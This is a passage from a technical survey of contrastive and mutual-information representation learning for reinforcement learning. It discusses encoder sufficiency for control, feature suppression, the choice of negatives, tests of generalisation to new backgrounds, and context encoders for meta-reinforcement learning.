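The counterexample for state-only information has four states, called here the start, corner A, corner B and the dock. In each state, the agent turns left or right with equal probability to generate the data. From the start, left leads to corner A and right leads to corner B. At corner A, right leads to the dock and left leads back to the start. At corner B, left leads to the dock and right leads back to the start. From the dock, each turn leads to one of the corners.

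Since the data policy turns at random, each corner leads to the dock half the time and to the start the other half. Without the action, the next state can't be used to tell the corners apart. The table gives the information, in nats, that three encoders achieve.

| Encoder | State-only | Forward |
|---|---|---|
| Separates all four states | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Merges the two corners | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Merges all four states | 0 | 0 |

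Merging the corners lowers the entropy of the next representation from 1.39 to 1.04 nats. It also makes the next representation easier to predict from the start and the dock, which cuts the remaining uncertainty from 0.69 to 0.35 nats. The two reductions cancel, so state-only information stays at its maximum. Forward information drops by half, because an agent that turns right at a merged corner could end up at either the start or the dock.

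Rakelly and colleagues ran value iteration, which computes a policy from known transitions, on the merged representation. The resulting policy achieved a return of 0.5, compared with 1.0 when using the original states.

This example depends on the data policy being random. If the agent had turned right 90% of the time, corner A would usually have led to the dock and corner B to the start, so merging them would have lowered the state-only information. When both the environment and the policy are deterministic, state-only information is sufficient. The same loss can therefore produce a good or a poor encoder, depending on which agent recorded the data.

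### How inverse information can lose a traffic light

Inverse information is appealing because it lets the encoder drop whatever the agent cannot influence. Rakelly (2022), in *Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control?*, illustrates the drawback using the example of a car approaching a traffic light. The car can stop or go, and the right choice depends on the colour. Suppose the encoder merges the red and green approaches but separates the states that follow. Anyone who sees the encoded states before and after can still tell whether the car stopped or went, so the inverse information remains at its maximum. Value iteration again achieves only half the optimal return.

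Requiring the encoder to predict the current reward does not help, because the two approaches have the same reward and the colour matters only for what comes next. However complicated the environment is, inverse information also cannot exceed the entropy of the action, which is 0.69 nats for two equally likely actions.

An encoder trained with an inverse objective can even lose parts of the state that the agent controls. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) gives the example of six states in a ring, where one action moves forward and the other moves back. If the encoder merges each state with the one opposite, the ring becomes a triangle. Each action can still be inferred from the states before and after it, so a one-step inverse model has zero error even though the encoder has lost information about the agent's position.

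Predicting the first action between states several steps apart can fix this, but the known guarantees depend on restrictive assumptions. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) lists these assumptions, which include a finite number of states and deterministic dynamics for the part of the world the agent controls. Even when they hold, according to *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024), the method can fail at any horizon if the agent can return to a state only at regular intervals, such as after an even number of steps. Adding a loss for predicting the next representation from the current one and the action restores the guarantee.

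Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, point out that a one-step action-prediction model captures a wall only when the agent is about to hit it, while a long-horizon model learns poorly from random data because the first of many random actions has little effect on the later state. Their method starts from one-step features and uses a forward model to extend them recursively to more distant obstacles. Pretraining with this method on random data sped up learning in several navigation tasks. For control, action prediction therefore works best when combined with some form of forward prediction.

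### The fruit and the gripper

Rakelly and colleagues tested whether neural networks fail in the ways the theory allows. In the game *catcher*, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling fruit. In *catcher-grip*, the paddle also has a gripper that must be open when the fruit arrives. The team collected 50,000 transitions with a random policy and trained an encoder on them for each objective, using contrastive losses for the forward and state-only objectives and action prediction for the inverse objective. They then froze each encoder and trained an SAC agent on its output. They also used a separate decoder to predict each object's position or state from that output.

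In *catcher*, the inverse encoder did not represent the fruit precisely, which makes sense because the agent cannot control where it falls. The agent trained on this encoder learned more slowly and ended with a lower return. Collecting the data with an optimal policy did not solve the problem.

In *catcher-grip*, the state-only encoder failed instead. Each action sets the gripper's state regardless of what it was before, so in data from random actions, the current state doesn't help predict the next one. The decoder recovered the gripper's state only about as well as chance, and the agent could at best move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. The forward encoder worked in both games, where agents using it did as well as or better than an agent that learned directly from images and rewards.

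The forward loss succeeds because the anchor includes the action. If the action is "close", the true next frame shows a closed gripper, so an encoder that represents the gripper can rule out every negative that shows it open. Representing the gripper therefore lowers this loss, but it does not lower the loss when the anchor is only the previous frame.

The differences grew when Rakelly and colleagues replaced the background with ten coloured circles, redrawn at random at each step. Learning directly from images then did poorly in both games, and the insufficient encoders did even worse than before. The forward encoder still worked on *catcher* when the circles bounced around the screen predictably, but they warn that a more complex background could use up the encoder's capacity. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that contrastive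 learning from video without actions is more susceptible than forward modelling to changes the agent cannot influence.

These experiments show that the failures can happen, but not how common they are. The games are simple, and each agent had five runs. Rakelly and colleagues also had to penalize the total information in the inverse encoder to make it discard what it did not need, whereas the state-only encoder lost the gripper without a penalty. ATC uses state-only pairs and did well on simulated robots, probably because a robot's limbs keep moving from one frame to the next, so their current positions predict their later ones. A state-only encoder is more likely to lose grippers, switches and headlights that the agent can change in a single step. Training the encoder with an ordinary reward loss as well may recover this information, which is not possible if the encoder is frozen.

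### What contrastive learning can provably recover

The sufficiency proof assumes unlimited data. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive UCB*, proved a result for finite data, in environments whose transition probabilities have a low-rank form:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\psi^*(s')^\top\phi^*(s,a)$$

Each vector has $d$ entries. For example, every move might take a robot to one of three rooms, with the exact spot in the room chosen at random. The entries of $\phi^*$ can then be the probabilities of the three rooms, and the entries of $\psi^*$ can be the probability of each spot given the room.

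These features make action values easy to learn. If the average value of a spot is 10 in the first room, 4 in the second and 0 in the third, an action that leads to them with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has an expected next value of 6. The agent has to learn three numbers instead of a value for every spot. In general,

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\phi^*(s,a)^\top w^\pi$$

where $w^\pi$ collects the average future values.

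Contrastive UCB learns the features with a two-way classification loss. Half of the examples pair a state and action with the true next state, and the other half pair them with a state drawn from a fixed distribution $p^-$. The ideal score is the density ratio $P(s'\mid s,a)/p^-(s')$, so multiplying it by $p^-(s')$ recovers the transition probability. Qiu and colleagues prove that after $k$ rounds, with high probability, the average squared distance between the estimated and true distributions of the next state is at most

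$$\frac{32\,d\,\log(2kH|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{C^2\,k}$$

$H$ is the length of an episode, $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of score functions the learner can choose from, and $\delta$ sets the allowed chance of failure. $C$ is the lowest density of any state under $p^-$.

The agent also earns a bonus for actions whose features differ from those of actions it has already tried. UCB stands for upper confidence bound, a standard way to explore by using optimistic value estimates for unfamiliar options. The number of episodes needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal return grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about four times as many episodes.

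The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The environment must have the low-rank form, the reward must be known in advance, the set of score functions must be finite and contain the right one, and training must find the best of them. The negatives must also cover every possible state, and if the rarest state becomes ten times rarer among them, the bound grows a hundredfold. A replay buffer contains only states the agent has visited, so the theorem does not cover the usual practice of drawing negatives from one.

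*Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) gives similar guarantees for a loss that, like InfoNCE, picks the true next state from a list. The guarantees cover both agents that explore and learning from fixed datasets. In both theories, the density ratio is the inner product itself, but in ordinary InfoNCE it is the exponential of the inner product, so the action values there are generally not linear in the learned vector.

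For the exponential version, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning*, pass the vector through a layer of sines and cosines. This makes a linear value function possible again in theory, though in practice they add one more layer. Negatives that are too easy to reject can leave the encoder with poor features, so their loss adds noise at several levels to both the positive and the negatives, which makes them overlap and the task harder. *Factorized Spectral Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps this loss and changes only the form of the score.

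Gao and colleagues tested four ways to learn such features, some contrastive and some not, on more than 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, without using the value loss to train the encoder. Agents with learned features generally outperformed agents without them, and the gains were larger on robots with more complex dynamics. This is good evidence that features learned from state, action and next state are useful for control, even where the theorems' assumptions fail.

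### A procedure for testing an encoder

The first step is to list every variable that the best action could depend on. For a robot that sorts parcels, the list might include its arm position, whether its gripper is open, the belt speed, the label on the parcel and whether a warning light is on. The list should include variables the robot cannot influence as well as those it can change in one step, because encoders trained with different losses tend to discard different variables.

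The next step is to freeze the encoder and train a small decoder, or probe, for each variable. A simulator provides the true values, while a real robot needs some labelled recordings. The probe should be tested on episodes it was not trained on, and each variable has to vary within those test episodes. Each variable also needs its own score, because an average over all of them can hide a complete failure on one. The scores become meaningful when compared with the error from always guessing the most common value and the error of a similar probe trained on the original observations.

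*Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2025) instead estimates the mutual information between the representation and each variable. One agent's representation contained information about both the position and the vertical velocity of a ball, while two others contained information about only the velocity. The estimator needed short vectors, so the paper first compressed each representation from 256 numbers to 13. This compression keeps the directions that vary most, so it could remove a variable that the encoder represents only weakly. A probe on the full vector avoids this risk.

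A failed probe does not prove that the information is missing. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, split the excess loss of a decision rule into three parts:

$$R_{\text{fitted}}-R_{\text{full}}=(R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{full}})+(R_{\text{allowed}}-R_{\text{best}})+(R_{\text{fitted}}-R_{\text{allowed}})$$

Here $R_{\text{full}}$ is the lowest possible loss with the full state, $R_{\text{best}}$ the lowest with any rule that uses the representation, $R_{\text{allowed}}$ the lowest within the chosen family of rules, and $R_{\text{fitted}}$ the loss of the trained rule. Reducing the first difference requires a new encoder, but a more flexible probe can reduce the second, and more data or better training can reduce the third.

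Li and Shen measured the first difference for a controller that decides whether a language model should help with a request, ask for more information or refuse. When the controller had only the policy text and two on/off features of the model's activations, the best possible rule had an average loss (on a scale from 0 to 1) 0.03 to 0.12 higher than with full information. This calculation can be exact only when the representation has a limited number of values. With continuous vectors, an unrestricted rule can memorise every example, so a designer has to rely on held-out episodes. If a larger probe still fails on the representation but succeeds on the original observations, the encoder has probably lost the variable.

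The kind of variable that is missing suggests what to change:

| Missing variable | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Set by the latest action, such as a gripper | The anchor has no action | Add the action to the anchor |
| Outside the agent's control, such as a falling fruit | The loss only predicts actions | Match state and action with the next state |
| Random at each step but relevant to reward, such as the lamp | It does not help predict the next state | Also predict the reward |

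Another useful check is to look for states with nearly the same representation but different best actions. Comparing these states in pairs can miss a conflict. For example, left and straight may be the best actions in one state, straight and right in another, and left and right in a third. Each pair of states shares a best action, but no action is best in all three. A policy that treats the three states alike will therefore choose wrongly at least a third of the time in at least one of them, even if it chooses at random. Li and Shen prove that with $m$ available actions, checking groups of up to $m$ states finds any such conflict. Checking whether all the action values match, as $Q^*$-sufficiency requires, avoids this problem.

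The last test compares the returns of two agents, one trained on the frozen representation and the other on the listed variables. The average error in predicted action values is a poor substitute for this comparison. When Rakelly and colleagues trained value networks to copy nearly optimal action values, the errors were about the same for sufficient and insufficient encoders, but the insufficient ones led to worse policies. They suspect that small errors in a few states changed which action the agent chose. If every probe succeeds but the agent with the true variables does much better, the probes' remaining errors may fall in states where small errors change the agent's choice.

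## Why a high bound does not promise generalisation

An encoder that passes all of these tests under training conditions can still fail when the background changes. Neither a low InfoNCE loss nor a tight bound on mutual information rules this out.

The InfoNCE loss is an average over pairs from the training data. If two encoders give the same output for every possible training image, they have the same loss, the same estimate of mutual information and the same true mutual information. But when the robot appears in front of a new background, one encoder might still encode its position correctly while the other's output is useless. No measurement on the training distribution can distinguish the two encoders, even with a better estimator of mutual information.

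This is true of any loss, including those that train networks with labels. Which encoder training finds depends partly on the network's inductive bias, its built-in tendency towards some solutions over others. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) concludes that a theory of contrastive learning must account for this bias. InfoNCE has the further weakness that the encoder only needs enough information to pick the positive out of a list, and one easy feature may be enough for that.

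### A shortcut worth 4.77 nats

Suppose a simulator picks one of 1,024 backgrounds at random for each episode. A robot is equally likely to be in any of 64 cells, whatever the background. The anchor is one frame and the positive is the next. For simplicity, the robot is in the same cell in both frames. The 127 negatives come from other episodes, so $K$ is 128 and the log-K cap is 4.85 nats.

An encoder that keeps only the background can distinguish the positive from every negative with a different background, so it incurs a loss only when a negative shares the anchor's background. The loss is zero if no negative does, which has probability 0.883, and $\log 2$ if exactly one does, which has probability 0.110. Including the rarer cases, the average loss is 0.08 nats and the estimate is 4.77 nats. The table compares this encoder with two others, assuming an ideal score function.

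| Encoder keeps | True information (nats) | Best estimate, K = 128 | Best estimate, K = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 6.93 | 4.77 | 6.93 |
| Position only | 4.16 | 3.88 | 4.16 |
| Both | 11.09 | 4.85 | 10.71 |

The background-only encoder gets a higher estimate than the position-only one, although it is useless for control and fails completely on new backgrounds. Once an encoder represents the background, adding the position improves the loss by only 0.08 nats, compared with 3.78 nats when there are 100,000 candidates.

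The cap therefore makes the problem worse, and the critics of the loose bound are partly right. Removing the cap would still not guarantee generalisation. The best encoder would then keep both features, but the loss would not constrain its output for a 1,025th background. The encoder might store the position in a different form for each background it has seen, or the policy might come to rely on the part of the vector that holds the background. More candidates help prevent feature suppression, in which the encoder loses the position, but they do not help with the other two failures.

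### Experiments with competing features

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, ran an experiment close to this example. They used SimCLR, a standard method that trains an encoder to match two altered copies of an image, and added channels encoding a random number that stayed the same in both copies. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the photograph completely. The 1,024 backgrounds in the example carry 10 bits. The extra bits did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, a model that has to reconstruct its input.

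Larger batches did not prevent the collapse. The cap could still be a cause, because doubling the batch raises it by only one bit, and Chen and colleagues estimate that 30 bits would take a batch of more than a billion. Larger batches also made almost no difference when the competing feature was a handwritten digit laid over a photograph.

A feature can also dominate the learned representation just because it is large. In another test, each image contained two handwritten digits, one always 20 pixels wide and the other up to 80. The table shows how often a linear classifier identified each digit from the encoder's output.

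| Width of the larger digit | Small digit, trained with labels | Small digit, SimCLR | Larger digit, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 87.5% | 99.0% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 24.9% | 99.1% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 20.3% | 99.4% |

An untrained network scored 16.5% on the small digit, so at 80 pixels SimCLR had learned almost nothing about it. Lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 raised SimCLR's score at 80 pixels to 39.9%. For an agent, the small digit could correspond to a ball and the large one to a moving background.

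A lower loss can even accompany a worse encoder. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, trained 33 encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss made fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. The encoders were trained with different settings, so this correlation does not show the effect of lowering the loss within a single run. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) also found that SimCLR and a second contrastive method neglected shape, but in favour of both texture and colour.

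Robinson and colleagues also prove that suppression does not depend on the cap. They assume infinitely many negatives and independent features, each evenly spread over a sphere. Under these assumptions, an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it keeps or discards any given feature. With infinitely many negatives, the loss has two parts. One falls as positives move closer together, and the other falls as the vectors spread more evenly over the sphere. An encoder that outputs just one evenly spread feature minimises both parts.

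The apparent conflict with the robot example, where extra candidates made the position worth keeping, comes from the different score functions. The robot example allowed any score function, while the theorem uses an inner product of unit vectors with a fixed temperature, which limits the range of the scores however many negatives there are.

Making the matching task harder, with a lower temperature or with negatives more similar to the anchor, improved how well the encoder represented texture and shape but worsened how well it represented colour. Robinson and colleagues' remedy, implicit feature modification, shifts the encoded candidates by a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that most worsens the match. With vectors of length 1 and temperature $\tau$, this lowers the positive's score by $\varepsilon/\tau$ and raises each negative's by the same amount. A feature that only just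 identified the positive is then no longer enough to identify it. Training on the original and shifted losses together reduced suppression and improved results on photographs and medical images.

### A looser bound that kept more

Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, connect missing features to the amount of information in the data. Their images stacked characters from different alphabets, and the positive showed the next letter of each alphabet. With 50,000 training examples, CPC's representation was nearly perfect for one character (55 possible combinations) or two (2,860), but much worse for three (137,280).

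They attribute the drop to the number of combinations exceeding the number of training examples, which is consistent with McAllester and Stratos's limit. This is plausible, but the experiment tests nothing between 2,860 and 137,280 combinations, so it can't show that the threshold is 50,000.

Wasserstein predictive coding, an alternative to CPC, keeps the InfoNCE loss but penalises score functions that change too quickly as the images change. The penalty stops a network from identifying the positive by magnifying one small difference, so it has to combine several differences to get the same gap in scores. In a test that matched the left and right halves of faces, classifiers predicting facial attributes from the learned representation scored 0.87, compared with 0.82 for CPC with a convolutional network and 0.85 for CPC with a fully connected one.

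The penalty can only lower the best achievable estimate, so this is another case where a looser bound gave a better encoder. This does not prove that the Wasserstein theory explains the improvement, because Ozair and colleagues enforce the constraint only approximately, as METRA does, and limiting how sharply a network can respond may help for simpler reasons. Their tests, like those of feature suppression, measure what an encoder leaves out and do not put an agent in new conditions.

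### When positives never differ in the background

In the robot example, the two frames of a positive pair always have the same background. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) shows that this alone can distort a representation. The paper's diversity condition requires that a positive have a nonzero probability of falling in any region of the state space that occurs in the data. Pairs that always share a background violate this condition.

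They describe each state as a point $(u,v)$ on a sphere, where $u$ is the part that a positive always shares with its anchor and $v$ is the part that can vary. A faithful encoder would preserve all distances between states. If the condition fails, however, this slightly squeezed map has a lower loss than any faithful one:

$$h_\lambda(u,v) = \frac{(u,\lambda v)}{\lVert (u,\lambda v)\rVert}, \qquad \lambda \text{ slightly below } 1$$

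Positives agree on $u$, so giving it more weight brings them closer together, which lowers the loss. Squeezing also spreads the points less evenly, which raises the loss, but for a small squeeze this increase is much smaller than the decrease. In the robot example, the encoder would exaggerate the background and compress the position. The proof again assumes infinitely many negatives, so a tighter bound would not help.

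The experiments used states with three coordinates and five ways of turning them into observations. When all coordinates varied within pairs, a general-purpose network recovered the states with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99 (1 is a perfect linear fit). When one coordinate was fixed, $R^2$ fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the five. For the fifth, it averaged 0.72 but varied widely between runs.

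Zaliaduonis and colleagues tried two remedies. Drawing negatives that shared the fixed coordinate gave an $R^2$ of 0.60 to 0.65 in all five cases. If the score averages over coordinates, an encoder that recovered two of the three and lost the fixed one would score about the same. Networks designed to reverse the process that produced the observations did better, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.88 in the four cases where such a network was available. Nobody has an exact inverse for camera images, but a suitable architecture may still help. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network beat a network without image-specific structure, and its lead grew when cropping was removed from the image augmentations.

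A more direct remedy is to change the background independently in the anchor and the positive. The background can no longer help identify the positive, but friction and other hidden properties of the episode still can. This requires a simulator or a way to cut objects out of the image, and it only protects against changes the designer thought of. It can also remove something the agent needs, as random colours did in the jumping game with red and green obstacles.

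### Negatives from the same episode

Another option is to leave the positives alone and take the negatives from the anchor's own episode. The negatives then share the anchor's background, so an encoder that captures only the background gives an estimate of zero. But anything else that stays constant within an episode also becomes useless for telling positives from negatives, including facts that matter for control, such as friction or the weight of a load. Robinson and colleagues prove a version of this for infinitely many negatives, showing that every encoder that minimises the loss discards any feature that positives and negatives always share.

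A mixture avoids both extremes. The next table uses the earlier robot example, with 128 candidates, to show how much the loss can still fall once the encoder represents the background.

| Negatives from the anchor's episode | Estimate from the background alone (nats) | Left for everything else (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.77 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 4.11 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 2.76 | 2.09 |
| 127 | 0 | 4.85 |

A single negative from the same episode makes the remaining incentive about nine times as large, because the background-only encoder now always has at least one candidate it can't rule out. Facts that last for the whole episode still help to reject the other 126. (With such negatives, $\log K - \mathcal{L}$ no longer bounds the overall mutual information, but it still shows what the encoder gains from each feature.)

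In *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on puzzles. One was Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes to target squares and each level has its own walls. They first trained an encoder in the usual way, with positives from later in the same trajectory and negatives from other trajectories. It almost immediately learned to pick out the positive with close to 100% accuracy. Yet distances between its vectors were a poor guide to how many moves separated two states, because the encoder had learned to recognise the walls. The same happened in Digit Jumper, where the layout of the board also identifies the trajectory.

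Their method, CRTR, takes several pairs from each trajectory in a batch, so each anchor also has negatives from its own trajectory. The theory behind it considers an ideal version in which all negatives share the anchor's context $C$, meaning whatever stays fixed throughout a trajectory. The loss then bounds the information that the state $X$ and its positive $X_+$ share once the context is known. If the state already reveals the context, as a Sokoban board reveals its walls, then

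$$I(X;X_+\mid C) = I(X;X_+) - I(X_+;C)$$

In the robot example, this is $11.09 - 6.93 = 4.16$ nats, which is exactly the information about position. The subtraction removes the information about context, even when that context is useful.

The practical version mixes negatives from the same trajectory with negatives from other trajectories. Using two pairs per trajectory improved performance in every environment where Ziarko and colleagues tested this setting. Larger numbers often made performance worse, and using only negatives from the same trajectory also hurt it.

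How negatives are sampled also matters. Giving each anchor one extra negative from its own trajectory, without making that state part of a pair, did not consistently improve performance in Sokoban. The CRTR paper suggests that the loss pushes such a state away from the anchor without pulling it towards anything, so its representation can drift. In CRTR, every negative is also the positive of another anchor, which prevents this drift.

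The encoders were tested on 1,000 puzzles per environment, using a search guided by distances between representations. CRTR's largest gains over ordinary contrastive learning were in Sokoban and Digit Jumper, where the layout is constant. It also helped with Rubik's Cube, which has no fixed context, though much of the cube stays the same from one move to the next. Without search, an agent that always moved to the neighbouring state closest to the goal took an average of 449 moves to solve the cube with CRTR and 1,830 with ordinary contrastive learning. On a sliding-tile puzzle, the averages were 82 and 120. Sokoban remained hard without search, probably because a wrongly pushed box can make a level impossible to solve.

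This is strong evidence that an encoder can be poor despite high contrastive accuracy, and that changing a few negatives can fix it. The evidence on generalisation is more limited. Ziarko and colleagues trained the encoder on Rubik's Cube sequences of 21 random moves, and it still worked on cubes scrambled with 1,000. However, they did not test puzzles with a changed appearance, such as new colours. CRTR also assumes known, deterministic moves, which few robots have.

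### Contrastive encoders that did generalise

Despite the negative results, contrastive encoders can sometimes handle new conditions. Policy similarity embeddings improved returns on unseen background videos, and other methods have also worked when their training pairs suited the test conditions.

*Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2022) also combines the two kinds of negatives. Its method, TED, trains a classifier to recognise pairs of consecutive observations. For each true pair, TED adds one false pair from the same episode and one whose observations come from different episodes. The encoder learns about features that stay fixed within an episode, such as colour, from the different-episode pairs, and about features that change, such as position, from the same-episode pairs.

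TED's classifier processes each number in the representation separately, which encourages the encoder to store different features in different places rather than discard the background. A new colour should then change only a few of the numbers and leave the rest usable. The loss classifies pairs one at a time, so it is contrastive but is not InfoNCE.

Dunion and colleagues trained simulated robots with colours from a narrow range, switched to colours the agents had never seen, and continued training. They added TED to two agents that already used altered images and compared them with several others, including CURL and DrQ. TED improved generalisation in every task. In many tasks, the agents with TED performed no worse after the switch, and in others they recovered faster than the baselines. Some baselines that had done equally well in training never recovered.

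On one task, using both kinds of false pair worked better than using either alone. Replacing the special classifier with an ordinary linear one reduced the benefit, so the false pairs don't account for all of it. Dunion and colleagues also measured how well each encoder separated the features, but this score is not a reliable guide to how well agents trained with different methods adapt. In one comparison on a pole-balancing task, CURL scored 0.92 and TED 0.64, although the agent with TED adapted better.

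*Improving Zero-shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Similarity Functions* (Mazoure, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) proposes GSF, a method that changes which observations the encoder treats as similar. For each training level, GSF predicts the discounted future sum of a signal, such as reward or how often the agent takes each action. It ranks the level's observations by this prediction and divides them into equal-sized groups. The encoder then learns to identify each observation's group with a softmax loss. Observations from different levels with similar ranks fall into the same group, so the encoder cannot find the right group just by recognising a level's background.

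They trained agents on fixed recordings from 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and tested them on the full range of levels. GSF did better overall than all the other methods compared, including CURL, policy similarity embeddings and CQL, the offline method that GSF builds on. They also trained agents on four robot tasks with two background variations and tested them on ten new variations. GSF again beat CQL, though with only three runs per task.

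The best signal depended on the environment. Rewards worked well in Procgen, where almost identical situations in two levels can require different actions. Grouping by actions worked better on the robot tasks. Users of GSF therefore still have to decide which differences matter. Its softmax loss over fixed groups is closer to ordinary classification than to matching individual pairs.

Batch composition may also matter in methods designed for other reasons. *Rollout Total Correlation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* combines InfoNCE with a model that predicts the next representation, and fills each batch with runs of consecutive steps. It reports better robustness than leading baselines to white noise and natural videos in the background. The paper attributes the benefit of these batches to longer-term correlations, but they also supply negatives from the same trajectory, which may partly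 explain the benefit. Learning well despite a distracting background is also easier than coping with one that was absent from training.

### A test for changed appearance

A useful test changes one factor at a time. To test backgrounds, a designer might train on 100 backgrounds and test on 20 others, drawing colours, camera angles, starting positions and dynamics from the same distribution in both sets. A second test can hold out camera angles and use the training backgrounds. For factors with a scale, such as brightness, it helps to test values between the training values separately from values outside their range. Changes in dynamics, goals or the policy that collects the data need their own tests.

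The main result is the return on held-out values before any further training, along with the gap between it and the return on training values. Both numbers are necessary. If one agent scores 800 in training and 500 on new backgrounds, and another scores 520 and 500, the gap shrinks from 300 to 20 but the second agent is no better on new backgrounds. Recovery after more training is also worth reporting, as Dunion and colleagues do, but it measures how well the agent adapts to the new values with further training.

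The comparison should include the same agent with the same altered images but without the contrastive loss. An agent trained on all the values, including the held-out ones, is a useful reference but not a strict upper limit. In several of Dunion and colleagues' tasks, TED beat such an agent because the wider range of colours made learning harder.

If the return drops, probes can help find the cause. The designer trains a probe for each important variable on episodes with the training backgrounds, then tests it on new episodes, some with those backgrounds and some with held-out ones.

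| Probe on familiar backgrounds | Probe on new backgrounds | Likely cause of the low return |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The encoder lost the variable |
| Succeeds | Fails | The encoder stores the variable differently on new backgrounds |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The policy relies on the background |

The first result calls for different pairs or negatives. The second suggests varying the background within positive pairs, and the third suggests training the policy on more backgrounds.

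One can also check for a shortcut before training any policy by measuring how often the frozen encoder and its score function identify the positive, first among negatives from other episodes and then among negatives from the same episode. In the robot example, a background-only encoder would be right 94% of the time with negatives from other episodes and less than 1% of the time with negatives from the same episode. A large drop suggests a shortcut but does not prove one, since states from the same episode are naturally harder to tell apart.

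To test whether the log-K cap is responsible for poor generalisation, the designer can retrain the encoder with more candidates while keeping the pairs, the proportion of same-episode negatives and the number of updates fixed. If the estimate rises but the return on new backgrounds doesn't, a tighter bound will not solve the problem.

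## Telling tasks apart when dynamics or data change

An agent can see a new background in a camera image, but it has to infer that a floor is slippery from the results of its actions. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. In the context-based version, an encoder maps recent transitions (each a state, action, reward and next state) to a context embedding $z$, which the policy $\pi(a \mid s,z)$ takes as an extra input. The networks usually stay fixed at test time, so whatever the agent learns about the new task has to reach the policy through $z$.

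### Contexts from the same task

Fu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Effective Context for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, train this encoder with InfoNCE. Their method, CCM, draws two separate batches of transitions from one task and uses one as the anchor and the other as the positive. Batches from the other training tasks are the negatives, one per task, so $K$ is the number of tasks. As in CURL, a momentum encoder processes the candidates, but CCM does not need altered copies because two batches from one task already differ.

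The log-K cap matters little in this design. Two independent batches from one task have only the task in common, so with 60 equally likely training tasks their mutual information is at most $\log 60$, or 4.09 nats. With one candidate per task, the cap is also $\log 60$. An encoder that identifies every training task reaches both limits but can still fail on a new task. If the tasks are target speeds, for example, the encoder could give the 60 speeds unrelated codes and have almost no loss, but the loss would not constrain the code for a 61st speed.

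Fu and colleagues tested simulated robots on values just outside the training range, such as target speeds of 2.5 to 3.0 after training on 0 to 2.5. They trained the encoder with the contrastive loss and a second loss, either the value loss or one for predicting the dynamics. Contrastive learning with the value loss generalised best to the new ranges. When the robot's mass varied within the training range, contrastive learning with dynamics prediction did better. These results are encouraging, but they come from only three trained models per environment and from tasks close to the training range.

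CCM also trains a separate policy to collect the context. This policy earns a bonus when a new transition makes the task easier to identify. The bonus is the difference between a lower bound and a supposed upper bound on mutual information. The upper bound is unreliable when the score function is learned. If the network gave every candidate the same score, the bound for 60 tasks would be $\log(60/59)$, or 0.017 nats, however much information the contexts shared. The bonus still worked as a heuristic, and in three sparse-reward environments CCM beat an agent with the same kind of encoder but no exploration policy.

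CCM trains its encoder on data from this exploration policy and uses the same policy to gather context at test time. Methods that learn from a fixed dataset cannot ensure that their training data and test-time context come from the same policy.

### When the encoder recognises the policy

Suppose the charging dock is on the left in one task and on the right in another, and the recordings come from policies trained for each task, which move towards the dock 90% of the time. Each step to the left then multiplies the odds of the left-hand task by nine, so three in a row give odds of 729 to 1 without any use of the rewards. If a policy trained for the right-hand dock gathers the context in the left-hand task, the same encoder will give equally high odds to the wrong task.

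As with the backgrounds, a better estimate of mutual information would not expose this shortcut, because the direction of travel over a long enough recording identifies the training task almost perfectly.

Yuan and Lu (2022), in *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, identify this weakness in FOCAL, a method from 2021 that learns from recordings. FOCAL pulls the embeddings of contexts from one task together and pushes those from different tasks apart:

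$$\mathcal{L}_{ij} = \begin{cases} \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 & \text{same task} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\beta}{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^n + \epsilon} & \text{different tasks} \end{cases}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the push, $n$ sets how quickly it fades with distance, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. This loss does not separate the effects of a task from the behavior of the policy that collected the data.

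### Comparing tasks at the same state and action

Yuan and Lu's fix, CORRO, changes both the encoder and the negatives. The encoder processes each transition separately, and a second network combines the resulting vectors into a weighted average. In the contrastive loss, the anchor and the positive are two transitions from the same task. Each negative keeps the anchor's state and action but has the reward and next state that another task would have produced.

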